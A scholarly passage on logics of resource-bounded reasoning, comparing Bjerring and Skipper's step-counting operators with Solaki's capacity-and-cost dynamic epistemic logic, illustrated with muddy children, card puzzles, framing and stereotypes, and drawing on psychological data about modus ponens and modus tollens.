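M, w ⊨ ⟨n⟩φ if and only if M′, w ⊨ φ for some M′ that is just like M except that a choice of n-expansions replaces the worlds the agent considers possible at w

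So ⟨n⟩Bφ is true when φ is true at every possible world she considers and derivable within n steps from the list at every impossible world she considers. The dual [n]φ requires φ to be true in all such models M′. Since M itself is one of these models, [n]Bφ is true exactly when Bφ is. Bjerring and Skipper admit that this makes the dual uninteresting.

Under this definition, when the muddy child draws her conclusion, another world replaces her impossible world. The new world has the same list plus the sentence "I am muddy". If the impossible world had disappeared without a replacement, she would have become omniscient.

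### Three uses of modus ponens

Let ℛ contain only modus ponens, and let the agent believe p, p → q, q → r and r → s. She considers two worlds possible. One is the actual world w, where p, q, r and s are all true. The other is an impossible world u, where only her four beliefs are true. The only expansion of w is w itself, so what she can infer depends entirely on u.

| n | Sentences derivable at u | Expansions of u | ⟨n⟩Bq | ⟨n⟩Br | ⟨n⟩Bs |
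|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | 2 | true | false | false |
| 2 | q, r | 4 | true | true | false |
| 3 | q, r, s | 8 | true | true | true |

With one step, the agent can replace u with a world that also lists q. She cannot add r, because deriving it takes two applications of modus ponens. With two steps, she can add q, r or both, and with three she can add any combination of q, r and s. One of the eight expansions for n = 3 adds s alone, so she can come to believe s without believing the intermediate conclusions q and r. The definition guarantees that she keeps her premises, but she may not remember how she derived s from them.

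If belief were closed under single steps, she would believe s at the outset, by the collapse argument of the previous section. In Bjerring and Skipper's logic, Bp and B(p → q) yield only ⟨1⟩Bq. Repeating the same inference would require Bq, which is false. We can still infer ⟨2⟩Br and then ⟨3⟩Bs, but each step of the collapse argument now adds one to the number in the operator.

Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose q follows from p₁, …, p<sub>k</sub> within n steps, and the agent can come to believe each p<sub>i</sub> after m<sub>i</sub> steps. Then she can come to believe q after m₁ + … + m<sub>k</sub> + n steps. For example, if she can reach p in one step and p → q in two, she can reach q in four, using the last step for modus ponens. When she already believes the premises, the theorem reduces to the principle that Bp₁, …, Bp<sub>k</sub> together imply ⟨n⟩Bq. Similarly, she can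 reach any logical truth that is provable from no premises within n steps.

Bjerring and Skipper use this result against Jago, who held that it is never determinate that an agent fails to know a particular trivial consequence of what she knows. They describe a simple artificial agent that believes only p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens just once. The agent determinately fails to believe p₂, the only trivial consequence of its beliefs. But if asked whether p₂, it can immediately answer yes. Bjerring and Skipper can explain this answer, because the question prompts an inference and ⟨1⟩Bp₂ is true. Calling the missing belief indeterminate would not explain it.

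### Where the number comes from

Bjerring and Skipper leave n and ℛ open so that a modeller can assign a large n and many rules to a powerful reasoner, and a small n and few rules to a weak one. An experienced logician may find it trivial that ¬q → ¬p entails ¬(p ∧ ¬q), while a first-year student does not. Solaki replies that they give no method for finding the number, and asks what could make n steps manageable and n + 1 too many. The vagueness that Jago attributed to knowledge now lies in the choice of n. The theorem holds for every n, but this vagueness matters if the logic is supposed to explain why a particular person missed a particular conclusion.

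The number of steps also depends on how we divide reasoning into rules. Suppose we add to ℛ a rule that takes p, p → q and q → r directly to r. Now r is one step away and s is two steps away, although the same sentences follow from the agent's beliefs. A value of n measured with one set of rules therefore means little with another.

Even with ℛ fixed, it is unclear whether all steps should count equally. Bjerring and Skipper find it plausible that standard rules such as modus ponens and conjunction introduction are each trivial to apply, but rules can all be trivial without being equally easy, and Rasmussen's earlier logic allowed different rules to take different amounts of effort. The limit of n steps also applies to each new sentence separately, so n does not measure the agent's total work. An agent with a hundred unrelated pairs of premises for modus ponens can draw all hundred conclusions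 in a single 1-expansion.

A stranger case has an agent who considers two impossible worlds, one listing p and p → q and the other listing r and r → q. No sentence is on both lists, so she has no beliefs. Yet one use of modus ponens adds q at each world, which makes ⟨1⟩Bq true. She can apparently acquire a belief in one step without believing any premises. An operator tied to particular premises would prevent this, because an inference from p and p → q would leave the second world unchanged.

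Solaki also points out that the theorem falls short of the test of competence that motivates it. A competent agent is supposed to answer yes immediately, but the theorem guarantees only that some series of n steps would lead her to the answer. For n = 1 the difference is slight, since the inference she needs is nearly obvious from the question. For n = 20 she may have to search through many derivations, and even a short proof can be very hard to find. The semantics counts only the steps in the successful derivation, not the failed attempts.

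Solaki also raised an objection about agents with inconsistent beliefs. In an early draft of the theory, no impossible world could contain both a sentence and its negation, so an agent who believed p, p → q and ¬q could never infer q. The later version drops this restriction, so the agent can infer q and believe both q and ¬q. What the agent can infer next depends on the rules in ℛ, which may include one for inferring any sentence from a contradiction. But expansions only add sentences, so the agent cannot respond to the contradiction by giving up p.

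The hardest question is what stops the reasoner. Bjerring and Skipper treat n as a measure of her cognitive resources, so she can infer nothing new when n is 0 and can reach any consequence if n is large enough. However, n appears only in the operators, and the model doesn't record how many steps she has taken or how many she has left. In the example above, ⟨1⟩⟨1⟩⟨1⟩Bs is true, so an agent who can take only one step at a time still gets to s if her limit resets after each inference. Someone who asked her about q, then r, then s could lead her there, and could lead her through a proof of any length in the same way. In *The Effort of Reasoning*, Solaki concludes that it is unclear what makes reasoning halt after n steps. She proposes that each inference uses up part of a limited capacity, and that the agent stops when she has too little left for the next one.

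## Charging the agent for each inference rule

Sonja Smets and Solaki published a model with this feature in 2018, in the first version of *The Effort of Reasoning*. Each inference rule requires a certain amount of the agent's limited capacity, and applying the rule leaves her with less. Capacity is part of the model, unlike Bjerring and Skipper's number n, so drawing an inference changes both the agent's capacity and the worlds she considers. The 2022 version keeps this design and adds ways for the agent to receive information from outside.

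Reasoning can use several resources at once, and running out of any one of them stops it. Solaki therefore lets the modeller choose a list of resources, such as time, memory and attention, and uses vectors with one entry per resource to represent how much each rule requires and how much capacity the agent has. If time comes first and memory second, a rule that requires (5, 2) takes five units of time and two of memory. An agent with capacity (5, 7) can apply the rule and will have (0, 5) left.

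### What a model contains

An inference rule ρ consists of a finite set of premises and a conclusion, all sentences of propositional logic. For example, {p, p → q} ⇝ q is an instance of modus ponens. Each rule is a particular instance, not a general pattern, so {r, r → s} ⇝ s is a different rule and may take a different amount of effort to apply. In the doctoral thesis *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, Solaki (2021) prefers instances because the effort of applying a pattern may depend on how complicated the sentences are.

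The modeller fixes the resources and a price c(ρ) for every rule in advance, and no inference changes them. A model M then consists of

- a non-empty set W of possible worlds and a non-empty set I of impossible worlds
- a rank ord(w) for each world of either kind, where a lower rank means a more plausible world
- the usual valuation V for the possible worlds, and a list C(u) of sentences for each impossible world u
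- a set ℛ(w) of the rules that the agent has available at w
- a vector cp, her capacity.

The formula Aρ is true if the rule ρ is available to the agent, meaning that she recognises it as truth-preserving and is able to apply it. Other formulas compare capacities with costs. For instance, cp ≥ c<sub>ρ</sub> is true if every entry of the agent's capacity is at least as large as the matching entry of ρ's cost. Spare memory cannot make up for missing time, so an agent with no units of time and five of memory, written (0, 5), lacks the capacity for a rule that costs (2, 2), even though her total is larger.

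The ranks replace the relation R. Since any two ranks are comparable, the agent cannot tell any two worlds in the model apart. She therefore knows φ, in the sense of K, if φ is true at every world, possible or impossible. The clause for □ also keeps its form but now includes impossible worlds, so neither kind of knowledge is closed under logical consequence.

Three conditions restrict the models.

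- Minimal Consistency: no impossible world lists both a sentence and its negation.
- Soundness of Rules: if the agent has ρ available at a possible world, and the premises of ρ are true there, so is the conclusion.
- Succession: suppose an impossible world u lists every premise of ρ, and adding the conclusion would not put a sentence and its negation on the same list. Then the model contains a world with the same propositional sentences as u plus the conclusion. This world is the successor of u under ρ.

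Minimal Consistency excludes much less than Bjerring's ban on blatantly impossible worlds. A world may list p, p → q and ¬q, because the contradiction appears only after the agent applies modus ponens. The worlds may also be partial, so Bjerring's theorem does not apply to them. Bjerring and Skipper require every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences to be the list of some world. Succession plays the same role but requires only the worlds that the agent could reach by reasoning from worlds already in the model.

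### What happens when the agent applies a rule

When the agent applies ρ, each world v gives way to the members of a set v<sup>ρ</sup>, which Solaki calls the ρ-radius of v. The radius of a possible world contains just that world, because the conclusion of a sound rule is already true wherever its premises are. For an impossible world u there are three cases:

- If u lacks one of the premises, u<sup>ρ</sup> = {u}.
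- If u lists all the premises and also a sentence that contradicts the conclusion, u<sup>ρ</sup> is empty.
- If u lists all the premises and nothing that contradicts the conclusion, u<sup>ρ</sup> contains only the successor of u.

Here, "contradicts" means only that u lists either the negation of the conclusion or a sentence whose negation is the conclusion.

Solaki's thesis illustrates the cases with an example in which Alice sees two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She knows that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The first card shows A and the second shows 7. Let v₁ and v₂ mean that the first and second card have a vowel, and let e₁ and e₂ mean that they have an even number. Besides the actual world, Alice considers two impossible worlds. One lists v₁ → e₁, v₁, v₂ → e₂ and ¬e₂. The other adds v₂ to these, which makes it inconsistent,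 although it passes Minimal Consistency.

Alice first applies modus ponens to the first card, which replaces both impossible worlds with successors that also list e₁. She then applies modus tollens, {v₂ → e₂, ¬e₂} ⇝ ¬v₂, to the second card. This replaces the world that lists neither v₂ nor ¬v₂ with one that lists ¬v₂. The world that lists v₂ has an empty radius, so it disappears. Alice now knows that the first card has an even number and that the second has no vowel, and she no longer considers a scenario that could not have been true.

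The model M<sup>ρ</sup> that results from applying ρ differs from M in three ways.

1. Its worlds are the members of all the radii taken together.
2. Each world takes the rank of the most plausible world it came from.
3. The new capacity is cp − c(ρ), entry by entry.

Alice starts with capacity (5, 4). Modus ponens uses (1, 2) and leaves (4, 2), and modus tollens then uses (3, 2) and leaves (1, 0). She has one unit of time left but no memory, so she cannot apply another rule that needs memory.

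It seems right for a minimally rational agent to delete a world when she discovers its contradiction, but doing so can give her too much knowledge. If Alice had considered only the actual world and the inconsistent one, a single use of modus tollens would have left her with only the actual world. That world is logically closed, so she would have become omniscient, knowing every consequence of what she knows, after using (3, 2) of her resources. She avoids this in Solaki's example only because she also considers an incomplete world, which remains after both inferences.

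### Three tests for an inference

The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ means that φ is true after the agent applies ρ. Its clause is

M, w ⊨ ⟨ρ⟩φ if and only if M, w ⊨ cp ≥ c<sub>ρ</sub>, and M, w ⊨ Aρ, and M<sup>ρ</sup>, w ⊨ φ

For ⟨ρ⟩φ to be true, the agent must have the rule ρ available and enough resources to apply it, and φ must be true afterwards. With this clause we can prove that she is competent as well as fallible. If at a possible world w she knows every premise of ρ, has ρ available and has enough resources to apply it, then ⟨ρ⟩Kψ is true at w, where ψ is the conclusion of ρ.

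By assumption, the agent has enough resources to apply ρ, and the rule is available to her, so we only have to show that ψ is true at every world of M<sup>ρ</sup>. Each of these worlds belongs to the radius of some world v in M. Since the agent knows the premises, they are all true at v.

1. If v is possible, its radius contains only v. The premises are true there and the rule is sound, so ψ is true there too.
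2. If v is impossible, it lists all the premises. Either its radius is empty, and there is nothing to check, or the radius contains the successor of v, which lists ψ.

The same argument works for □, because each world takes its rank from one of the worlds it came from.

This principle replaces closure under known implication and avoids the collapse that closure under single steps produced. Take the agent who knows p, p → q, q → r and r → s. If each use of modus ponens has cost (2, 2) and her capacity is (5, 7), she can derive q, which leaves (3, 5), and then r, which leaves (1, 3). That is too little to derive s. Asking about q, r and s in turn could lead Bjerring and Skipper's agent to s, but it does not help this agent, because every answer draws on the same capacity.

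Charging for particular rules also settles two of the other difficulties with counting steps. An agent with a hundred unrelated pairs of premises is charged separately for each of the hundred conclusions she draws. If she considers one impossible world that lists p and p → q and another that lists r and r → q, she can no longer come to know q in a single step, because applying the rule {p, p → q} ⇝ q doesn't change the second world.

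### The muddy child runs out of time

Solaki uses the model to explain how a child could fail the muddy children puzzle with only two muddy children. Let p be "b said no" and q be "I am muddy", as before. Child a has already worked out that if she is clean, b does not say no, so she knows ¬q → ¬p. She has also heard b say no. She has two rules:

- transposition (TR), {¬q → ¬p} ⇝ p → q, which costs (5, 2)
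- modus ponens (MP), {p, p → q} ⇝ q, which costs (2, 2).

Her capacity is (5, 7), where the first number is time. The model has four worlds, and only w₁, the actual world, is possible.

| World | Rank at first | True there | After transposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 0 | ¬q → ¬p, p | gives way to w₂ |
| w₁ | 1 | all the facts, including p and q | stays at rank 1 |
| w₂ | 2 | ¬q → ¬p, p, p → q | moves to rank 0 |
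| w₃ | 3 | ¬q → ¬p, p, p → q, q | stays at rank 3 |

At w₁, the child's revisable knowledge depends only on w₀ and w₁, because the other two worlds are less plausible. She knows ¬q → ¬p and p in this sense, but not p → q or q, because w₀ lists neither. Transposition replaces w₀ with w₂, which takes over its rank, so she now knows p → q. She has both premises for modus ponens, and the rule is available to her. But she has only (0, 5) left, which leaves no time, and the inference needs two units of it. So ⟨TR⟩¬⟨MP⟩□q is true at w₁, which means that after transposing the conditional, the child cannot come to know by modus ponens that she is muddy.

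She would have needed a capacity of at least (7, 4) to apply modus ponens, which would have replaced w₂ with w₃, leaving q true at every remaining world. Her evidence and logic are sound, and she has memory left over. According to Solaki, the example shows why failure is even more likely with three or more muddy children, where standard logics always predict success.

The order of her inferences matters too, because the clause for ⟨ρ⟩φ does not require the agent to know the premises of ρ. Suppose the child tries modus ponens before transposition. At w₀ the premise p → q is missing, so w₀ stays where it is and she learns nothing. The attempt still uses up (2, 2) of her resources, and the remaining (3, 5) is too little for transposition. Bjerring and Skipper's count left out failed attempts, whereas here a failed attempt can leave the agent without enough resources for the inference she needed.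 The logic determines what would follow from each sequence of attempts and whether she has the resources for it, but it does not predict which rule she will try.

### Hearing something for free, or at a price

The example so far starts after the child has heard b's answer. Solaki's 2022 version also models the hearing itself, using the public announcement [ψ!] for any propositional sentence ψ. Under the usual clause, the updated model M<sup>ψ!</sup> keeps only the worlds, possible or impossible, at which ψ is true. Their ranks and available rules stay the same, and the announcement uses none of the agent's capacity.

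Before b speaks, Solaki's model has a second possible world, where a is clean and b says yes, and some impossible worlds that list ¬p. Child a thinks it more plausible that she is clean, and she can't correct this by inference because she lacks the evidence. The announcement of p deletes the worlds where b says yes and leaves the four worlds in the table. If her capacity is at least (7, 4), then [p!]⟨TR⟩⟨MP⟩□q is true at the actual world. After hearing the answer, she can transpose the conditional and draw her conclusion. Both inferences use some of her capacity, but hearing the answer uses none.

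In models with only possible worlds, deleting the worlds where ψ is false is the same as keeping only the worlds where ψ is true. The two rules differ for an impossible world that lists neither ψ nor ¬ψ. Solaki deletes such worlds too, because the agent trusts the announcement completely. If one stayed in the model, ψ would not be true at every world, and the agent would not know what she had just heard.

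This reason is sound for ψ, but deletion has a side effect. Suppose it is raining and someone tells the child in the table so. None of the three impossible worlds lists "it is raining", so the announcement would delete them all and leave only w₁. The child would then know that she is muddy without using any resources or drawing any inference. The model would also break the rule that I must not be empty. A modeller can prevent this by including impossible worlds that already list the weather, just as Solaki's model includes impossible worlds that list p before b has spoken. The modeller could also have the announcement add its sentence to the lists that don't mention it, as an inference adds its conclusion.

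Free announcements also affect the reduction axioms. The equivalence [ψ!]Kφ ↔ (ψ → K[ψ!]φ) is still valid, because Solaki evaluates announcement formulas by the same clause at possible and impossible worlds. Standard dynamic epistemic logic would then simplify the formula inside K. For an atomic sentence p, [p!]p is equivalent to p → p, so this step would turn [p!]Kp into p → K(p → p). The step fails here because [p!]Kp is valid and p → K(p → p) is not, since a fallible agent may have to reason before she knows even p → p. Solaki instead obtains a complete proof system for inferences by translating the models into ones without impossible worlds, and announcements need an extra operator in that translation.

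Taking in a message may itself require effort. Johan van Benthem distinguished implicit from explicit observation, and Solaki compares this with the difference between seeing something and seeing that it is so. An effortful announcement deletes the same worlds as a free one but also subtracts a price c(ψ) from the agent's capacity. Its clause adds a test of price:

M, w ⊨ [ψ!]φ if and only if either ψ is not true at w, or both M, w ⊨ cp ≥ c<sub>ψ</sub> and M<sup>ψ!</sup>, w ⊨ φ

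Solaki assumes for simplicity that all propositional announcements cost the same, but grants that complicated sentences are probably harder to take in. Even a small cost can matter. If listening to b costs (1, 1), child a has (4, 6) left, which is not enough for transposition. She still has enough for modus ponens, but without transposition she lacks one of its premises.

The clause works less well when the agent lacks the resources to process a message. If ψ is such a message and is true, [ψ!]φ is false for every φ. We might want to say that an exhausted child still does not know ψ after someone tells her, but both [ψ!]¬Kψ and [ψ!]Kψ are false in this case. The logic treats the announcement as impossible, although people often speak to tired listeners.

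Ranks become useful when the speaker is reliable but not infallible. In that case, Solaki replaces the announcement with a radical upgrade, which makes every world where ψ is true more plausible than every world where it is not, and keeps the old order within each group. It deletes no worlds. After an upgrade with p, the child has revisable knowledge that b said no, but she does not know it in the sense of K. If she has the resources for both inferences, she comes to have revisable knowledge that she is muddy, a conclusion no more secure than her premise.

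### Gaining and losing rules

An agent who has the capacity for an inference may still fail to draw it because she does not have the rule. Alice, for example, might be at ease with modus ponens but never have grasped modus tollens. Solaki's *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* adds the operators [+ρ] for learning a rule ρ and [−ρ] for forgetting it. Learning ρ adds it to the set of available rules at every possible world if ρ is sound, and has no effect otherwise. Forgetting ρ removes it from those sets. Neither operation changes the worlds, their lists or the agent's capacity.

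Learning a rule therefore makes it available to the agent without giving her any new knowledge of the facts. If Alice lacks modus tollens (MT), ⟨MT⟩K¬v₂ is false however much capacity she has. Once she learns the rule, she can apply it if she has enough capacity, so [+MT]⟨MT⟩K¬v₂ may be true. Similarly, if Alice forgets modus tollens after using it, she still knows that the second card has no vowel but can no longer use the rule.

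Solaki's thesis defines learning slightly differently. When the agent learns ρ, the update also deletes every possible world where the premises of ρ are true and the conclusion is false. A rule of logic has no such worlds, so the two definitions agree for those rules. But learning a rule like {p} ⇝ q would delete the possible worlds where p is true and q is false, so the agent would gain information about the facts as well as a habit of inference. Restricting the rules to those of logic, as the 2022 version does, ensures that the agent gains only the habit.

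Under both definitions, learning a rule uses no resources. Alice spends three units of time whenever she uses modus tollens but none learning it, although most logic students find the rule harder to learn than to use. It would be easy to make learning use resources too, since effortful announcements already do so without being inferences.

### Worlds that the modeller must supply

An inference moves the agent from one world to another that is already in the model, and Succession guarantees that this other world exists. So the modeller has to supply every stage of every line of reasoning before the agent begins. The muddy child's model, for example, includes w₂ and w₃ only because she might need them.

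This causes a technical problem in the 2022 version, where an update removes every world that belongs to no radius. If the child has plenty of capacity and applies modus ponens first, w₃ replaces w₂ in the model, while w₀ stays. She then applies transposition. The successor of w₀ should be w₂, but w₂ is gone, so the radius of w₀ is empty and w₀ is removed too. Only w₁ and w₃ are left, and q is true at both, so the child knows that she is muddy even though she tried modus ponens before she had its second premise. The first update produced a model that violates Succession, contrary to Solaki's remark that updates preserve all the required properties.

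The definition in Solaki's thesis avoids the problem by separating the stock of impossible worlds from the worlds that the agent currently considers. An inference changes only the worlds being considered. World w₂ remains in stock, so transposition can still lead to it from w₀. After making the two inferences in the wrong order, the child knows p → q but not q, which is the right result. A later chapter of the thesis drops Succession. The update then builds the new impossible world by copying the old list and adding the conclusion, so the modeller no longer has to foresee what the agent will infer.

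*Realizing impossibilities* (Mai 2023) does without successors by letting reasoning only delete worlds. It proposes an operator [φ] for realising that φ, which removes the impossible worlds where φ is not true and keeps all the possible worlds. An agent who knows a conjunction of two factual sentences then knows either conjunct after realising that conjunct. More generally, if φ → ψ is valid and ψ is factual, anyone who knows φ knows ψ after realising ψ. This approach is much simpler than Succession and radii, but as in Duc's logic, the length of the proof makes no difference, and realising a sentence uses none of the agent's resources.

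Deleting worlds can also make the agent omniscient again. If the child considers only the actual world and one impossible world that does not list q, realising q deletes the impossible world and leaves only the actual one. Solaki's successor worlds are cumbersome, but they prevent this whenever the conclusion contradicts nothing on that world's list.

### Thoughts the agent cannot have

The agent can reason only with sentences of propositional logic. This excludes inferences about "all" and "some", which were the only ones that Hintikka's changing urns affected. Each rule derives a further sentence from sentences the agent already has, and the agent cannot suppose something and later discharge the supposition. This excludes most of the muddy child's argument, which began with the supposition that she was clean. Solaki's example starts later, when the child already has the conditional ¬q →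 ¬p.

Solaki also requires every rule to be sound, because knowledge should rest on inferences that preserve truth and because nobody could measure the resources required for every arbitrary combination of premises and conclusion. This is reasonable in a theory of knowledge, but it means the agent can go wrong only by stopping too soon. People also make mistakes such as inferring p from p → q and q, often quickly and with little effort. The thesis notes that a logic of belief could admit unsound rules.

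The child cannot think about her own reasoning either, because Solaki does not apply K or □ to formulas about capacity and cost, or to formulas of the form ⟨ρ⟩φ. If she has no time left, she cannot know it, and she cannot know before she begins that two more inferences would give her the answer. People use such knowledge when they decide whether to persist with a problem or drop it.

Rules for introspection may close part of this gap. In the paper that introduced learning and forgetting, Solaki adds rules that take an agent from Kφ to KKφ and so on, together with a version of Succession that supplies the worlds the agent needs. An agent may have all of these rules in principle and still reflect only to a limited depth, because each level has a cost. In an example from the thesis, someone holds a racist belief without believing that she holds it. Her capacity is (15, 5), and the introspective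 rule that would reveal the belief to her costs (10, 3), so she can apply it once but not twice. With these rules an agent can find out what she believes or knows, but not how much capacity she has.

The model also has no operation that restores capacity the agent has used. Inferences and effortful announcements reduce capacity, and the other operations leave it unchanged. This may be adequate for a single attempt at a puzzle, but a child who runs out of time today can return to the problem tomorrow. To represent that, the modeller has to start a new model that gives the child new capacity.

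All these results depend on the costs assigned to the rules, which the definitions do little to constrain. The thesis repeats the muddy child example with modus ponens at (1, 2) instead of (2, 2), and the child still fails. A different choice of rules would change the outcome. Apart from a double negation, transposition followed by modus ponens amounts to a single modus tollens, which takes the child directly from ¬q → ¬p and p to q. Modus tollens cost Alice (3, 2). At that cost the child could have reached her conclusion with (2, 5) left over, but the two separate steps cost (7, 4), which exceeded her capacity. Solaki's numbers are only illustrations, and nothing in the model relates the cost of a rule to the costs of the steps it combines. Whether such a child should succeed depends on which inferences people make in one step and how hard they find them.

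## Setting the costs from evidence about human reasoning

Whether we should expect the muddy child to solve her puzzle depends on how hard people find each inference, which psychologists have been measuring since at least the 1970s. Much of the evidence Solaki uses compares modus ponens with modus tollens, the two rules Alice applied to her cards.

### Why modus tollens is harder

In an experiment published in 1979, Marcus and Rips asked people whether a conclusion followed from its premises and timed their answers. Solaki's thesis reports these results:

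| Rule | Answered "follows" | Answered "doesn't follow" |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 98%, after 1,907 ms | 2%, after 2,119 ms |
| Modus tollens | 52%, after 2,882 ms | 48%, after 2,245 ms |

Both rules are valid, so "follows" was always the right answer. Nearly everyone accepted modus ponens, but only about half accepted modus tollens, and they took almost a second longer to do so. Those who rejected modus tollens answered faster than those who accepted it, which suggests that the correct answer took reasoning that the others skipped.

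The same difficulty appears in the selection task that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. People see four cards like Alice's, showing A, K, 4 and 7, and say which they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7. As in Alice's case, the A calls for modus ponens and the 7 for modus tollens. Most people choose A and 4, or only A. In early versions of the task, fewer than 10% chose correctly.

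Psychologists disagree about why modus tollens is harder than modus ponens. According to Lance Rips's 1994 theory, people reason with formal mental rules that include modus ponens but not modus tollens. To get from p → q and ¬q to ¬p, they have to suppose p, derive q by modus ponens, notice that this contradicts ¬q, and reject the supposition. Philip Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne think instead that people imagine situations in which the premises are true. Someone who hears p → q at first imagines only a situation where p and q are both true. If she then learns p, she can infer q directly from that situation. If she learns ¬q, she has to discard it and consider all three situations that the conditional allows to find the one where p and q are both false.

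Both theories predict that modus tollens is harder than modus ponens, but they suggest different ways of measuring its cost. We would count the steps in a mental proof under Rips's theory, and the situations a person must consider under Johnson-Laird and Byrne's. Under the second theory, we would expect modus tollens to need more memory as well as more time, but in Alice's example the two rules differ only in time.

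As evidence that basic rules should have different costs, Solaki and colleagues also cite Rijmen and De Boeck's 2001 experiments on how much individual rules contribute to the difficulty of longer problems. But a correct answer does not guarantee that the person used the rule. In *A latent class model for individual differences in the interpretation of conditionals*, Rijmen and De Boeck (2003) investigated the hypothesis that the least sophisticated reasoners get modus tollens right by misreading the premise. They take "if p then q" to mean that p and q are either both true or both false, so ¬p follows from ¬q at once. If this is correct, some of the 52% who accepted modus tollens may have found it easy because they misread the premise, which would make the rule's true cost higher than their answers suggest.

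### From an ordering to a cost

These experiments support ranking rules by difficulty, with modus ponens easier than modus tollens. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak called for such a ranking in his book *Minimal Rationality* (1986). He argued that people have limited brains, time and memory, so we cannot require them to draw every appropriate inference or remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. According to Cherniak, even an imaginary supercomputer could not keep 138 beliefs consistent. A truth table for 138 atomic sentences has 2<sup>138</sup> lines, more than 10<sup>41</sup>. A minimally rational agent draws some of the appropriate inferences and removes some of the inconsistencies. To say which ones, Cherniak wanted a theory of feasible inferences that ranks them by difficulty, and a theory of how human memory is organised.

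A logic with capacities needs more than an ordering of the rules by cost. Suppose that time is the only resource, the agent has five units of it, and modus ponens costs two. She can apply modus ponens and modus tollens once each if modus tollens costs three, but not if it costs four, even though the ordering is the same in both cases.

The experiments don't determine these costs. In Marcus and Rips's data, accepting modus tollens took about one and a half times as long as accepting modus ponens, but in Alice's example it takes three times as long. Neither ratio is clearly right, because a response time presumably also includes reading the question and giving the answer. Solaki's own numbers also vary. The 2019 paper assigns modus ponens a cost of (3, 2) in one example and (2, 2) in another, while the thesis changes it to (1, 2) in both. Solaki says that the difficulty of a rule, whether as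 a general pattern or as a particular instance, is not empirically settled, and offers a framework that could use better numbers if they become available.

The percentages are even harder to turn into costs. In Solaki's 2022 model, a person may fail to apply modus tollens because the rule is not available to her, she lacks the capacity for it, or she never tries it. All three would produce the answer "doesn't follow", but only a lack of capacity is evidence about the cost.

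Difficulty also depends on what the sentences are about. In Griggs and Cox's 1982 version of the selection task, the rule was that anyone who drinks alcohol in a certain place must be over 18. People did much better with this rule than with letters and numbers, although the logical form was the same. This is a good reason to assign costs to particular instances, as the 2022 model does, but also means that a cost measured for one instance may be wrong for another.

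Even for a single instance of a rule, whether people draw the inference can depend on what else they are told. Ruth Byrne told people that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to write. They concluded by modus ponens that she would study late. When Byrne added that the woman will study late if the library stays open, people often stopped drawing this conclusion. The two original premises had not changed, so a fixed cost for that instance of modus ponens cannot explain the difference. The extra premise probably makes people read the first conditional as having an unstated condition.

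For the part of the cost that comes from complicated sentences, Solaki suggests consulting Jacob Feldman's research on how people learn concepts. Feldman measures the complexity of a concept by the length of the shortest formula that defines it, so "red and square, or red and not square" is as simple as "red", since the two are equivalent. This may be a good measure of how hard a concept is to learn, but it cannot be used unchanged as a cost of reasoning, because a reader of the longer description has to do some work to see that it amounts to "red". A logic of costly inference needs costs that depend on how a sentence is written.

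### Fast upgrades and slow inferences

People form many beliefs without effort, but we have so far assumed that all reasoning requires it. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic, associative thinking from slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking. Daniel Kahneman's popular book calls them System 1 and System 2, though each is a family of processes. Experiments on belief bias show how the two can conflict. From the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, many people conclude that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This conclusion is believable but does not follow; the premises imply instead that some cigarettes are not addictive. People do worse under time pressure, as we would expect if checking an argument takes time.

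In *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, Solaki and colleagues model fast thinking as a radical upgrade with whatever information the agent receives. The upgrade uses none of her capacity, and she does not check whether valid reasoning supports her new belief. Slow thinking consists of applying inference rules, which uses capacity. A rule is a general pattern, such as modus ponens, and the agent has to choose which premises to apply it to.

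Their main example is about a patient called Jill. Let s be "the odds of survival one month after surgery are 90%", m be "mortality within one month of surgery is 10%", and r be "the surgery is safe". The actual world is w₁, and the other two worlds are impossible.

| World | Rank | True there | After modus ponens |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 0 | s, s → r, s → m, r | stays, or gives way to w₂ |
| w₁ | 1 | all the facts, including s, m and r | stays |
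| w₂ | 2 | s, s → r, s → m, r, m | takes rank 0 if it replaces w₀ |

Jill believes s and r and has revisable knowledge of both. She neither believes nor knows m, because w₀ does not list it. With time first and memory second, her capacity is (15, 9) and modus ponens costs (3, 2).

World w₀ contains the premises for two uses of the rule. If Jill applies it to s and s → r, she gets r, which is already on the list, so w₀ stays where it is. If she applies it to s and s → m, she gets m, so w₂ replaces w₀ and takes its rank. Either way, her capacity falls to (12, 7).

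In this logic, ⟨MP⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one possible application of modus ponens. ⟨MP⟩□m and ⟨MP⟩¬□m are both true, because Jill can work out the mortality rate or use the same effort to confirm that the surgery is safe, which she already believed. The dual [MP]φ means that φ is true after every possible application. For Jill, [MP]□s is true but [MP]□m is not.

This representation of choice is more realistic than a list of separately named instances, since we can describe someone as trying modus ponens without saying in advance what she will infer. But because the agent chooses an instance separately at each world, she can derive the same conclusion from different premises at different worlds, and so come to know it in one step without having known any of those premises. Bjerring and Skipper's logic has the same drawback. The 2022 model avoids it by fixing the premises.

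### Framing, stereotypes and anchors

Solaki and colleagues apply the model to three well-known biases. The first is the framing effect, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions. For example, an operation sounds safer when doctors quote the survival rate than when they quote the mortality rate. Standard logics of belief cannot represent this, because in these logics an agent who believes one description also believes the other.

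To represent it here, we can let two impossible worlds tie for most plausible. One lists s and s → m but not m, and the other lists m and m → s but not s, so the patient believes neither s nor m. If she overhears m in the waiting room, an upgrade makes the second world the most plausible, and she believes m but not s. She then comes to believe s after one use of modus ponens.

We can extend this to explain why the survival rate is more reassuring. If the patient also has the conditional s → r, she needs one inference to conclude that the surgery is safe after hearing the survival rate, and two after hearing the mortality rate. It is less clear why the effect should last, since most patients can manage a second use of modus ponens. The paper mentions that slow thinking can be lazy as well as short of resources, but the model doesn't specify when slow thinking starts.

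In the example about stereotypes, Jack, Jill and John have ordered one vegan, one meat and one fish dish at a restaurant. The waiter knows that Jack is an animal rights activist and that John nearly always has meat, so he believes that Jack will get the vegan dish and John the meat. It follows that Jill ordered fish, but the waiter does not draw this conclusion because he vaguely assumes that Jill eats as Jack does. In the model, his most plausible world contains the two beliefs about Jack and John and a conditional from them to the conclusion about Jill, but not the conclusion itself.

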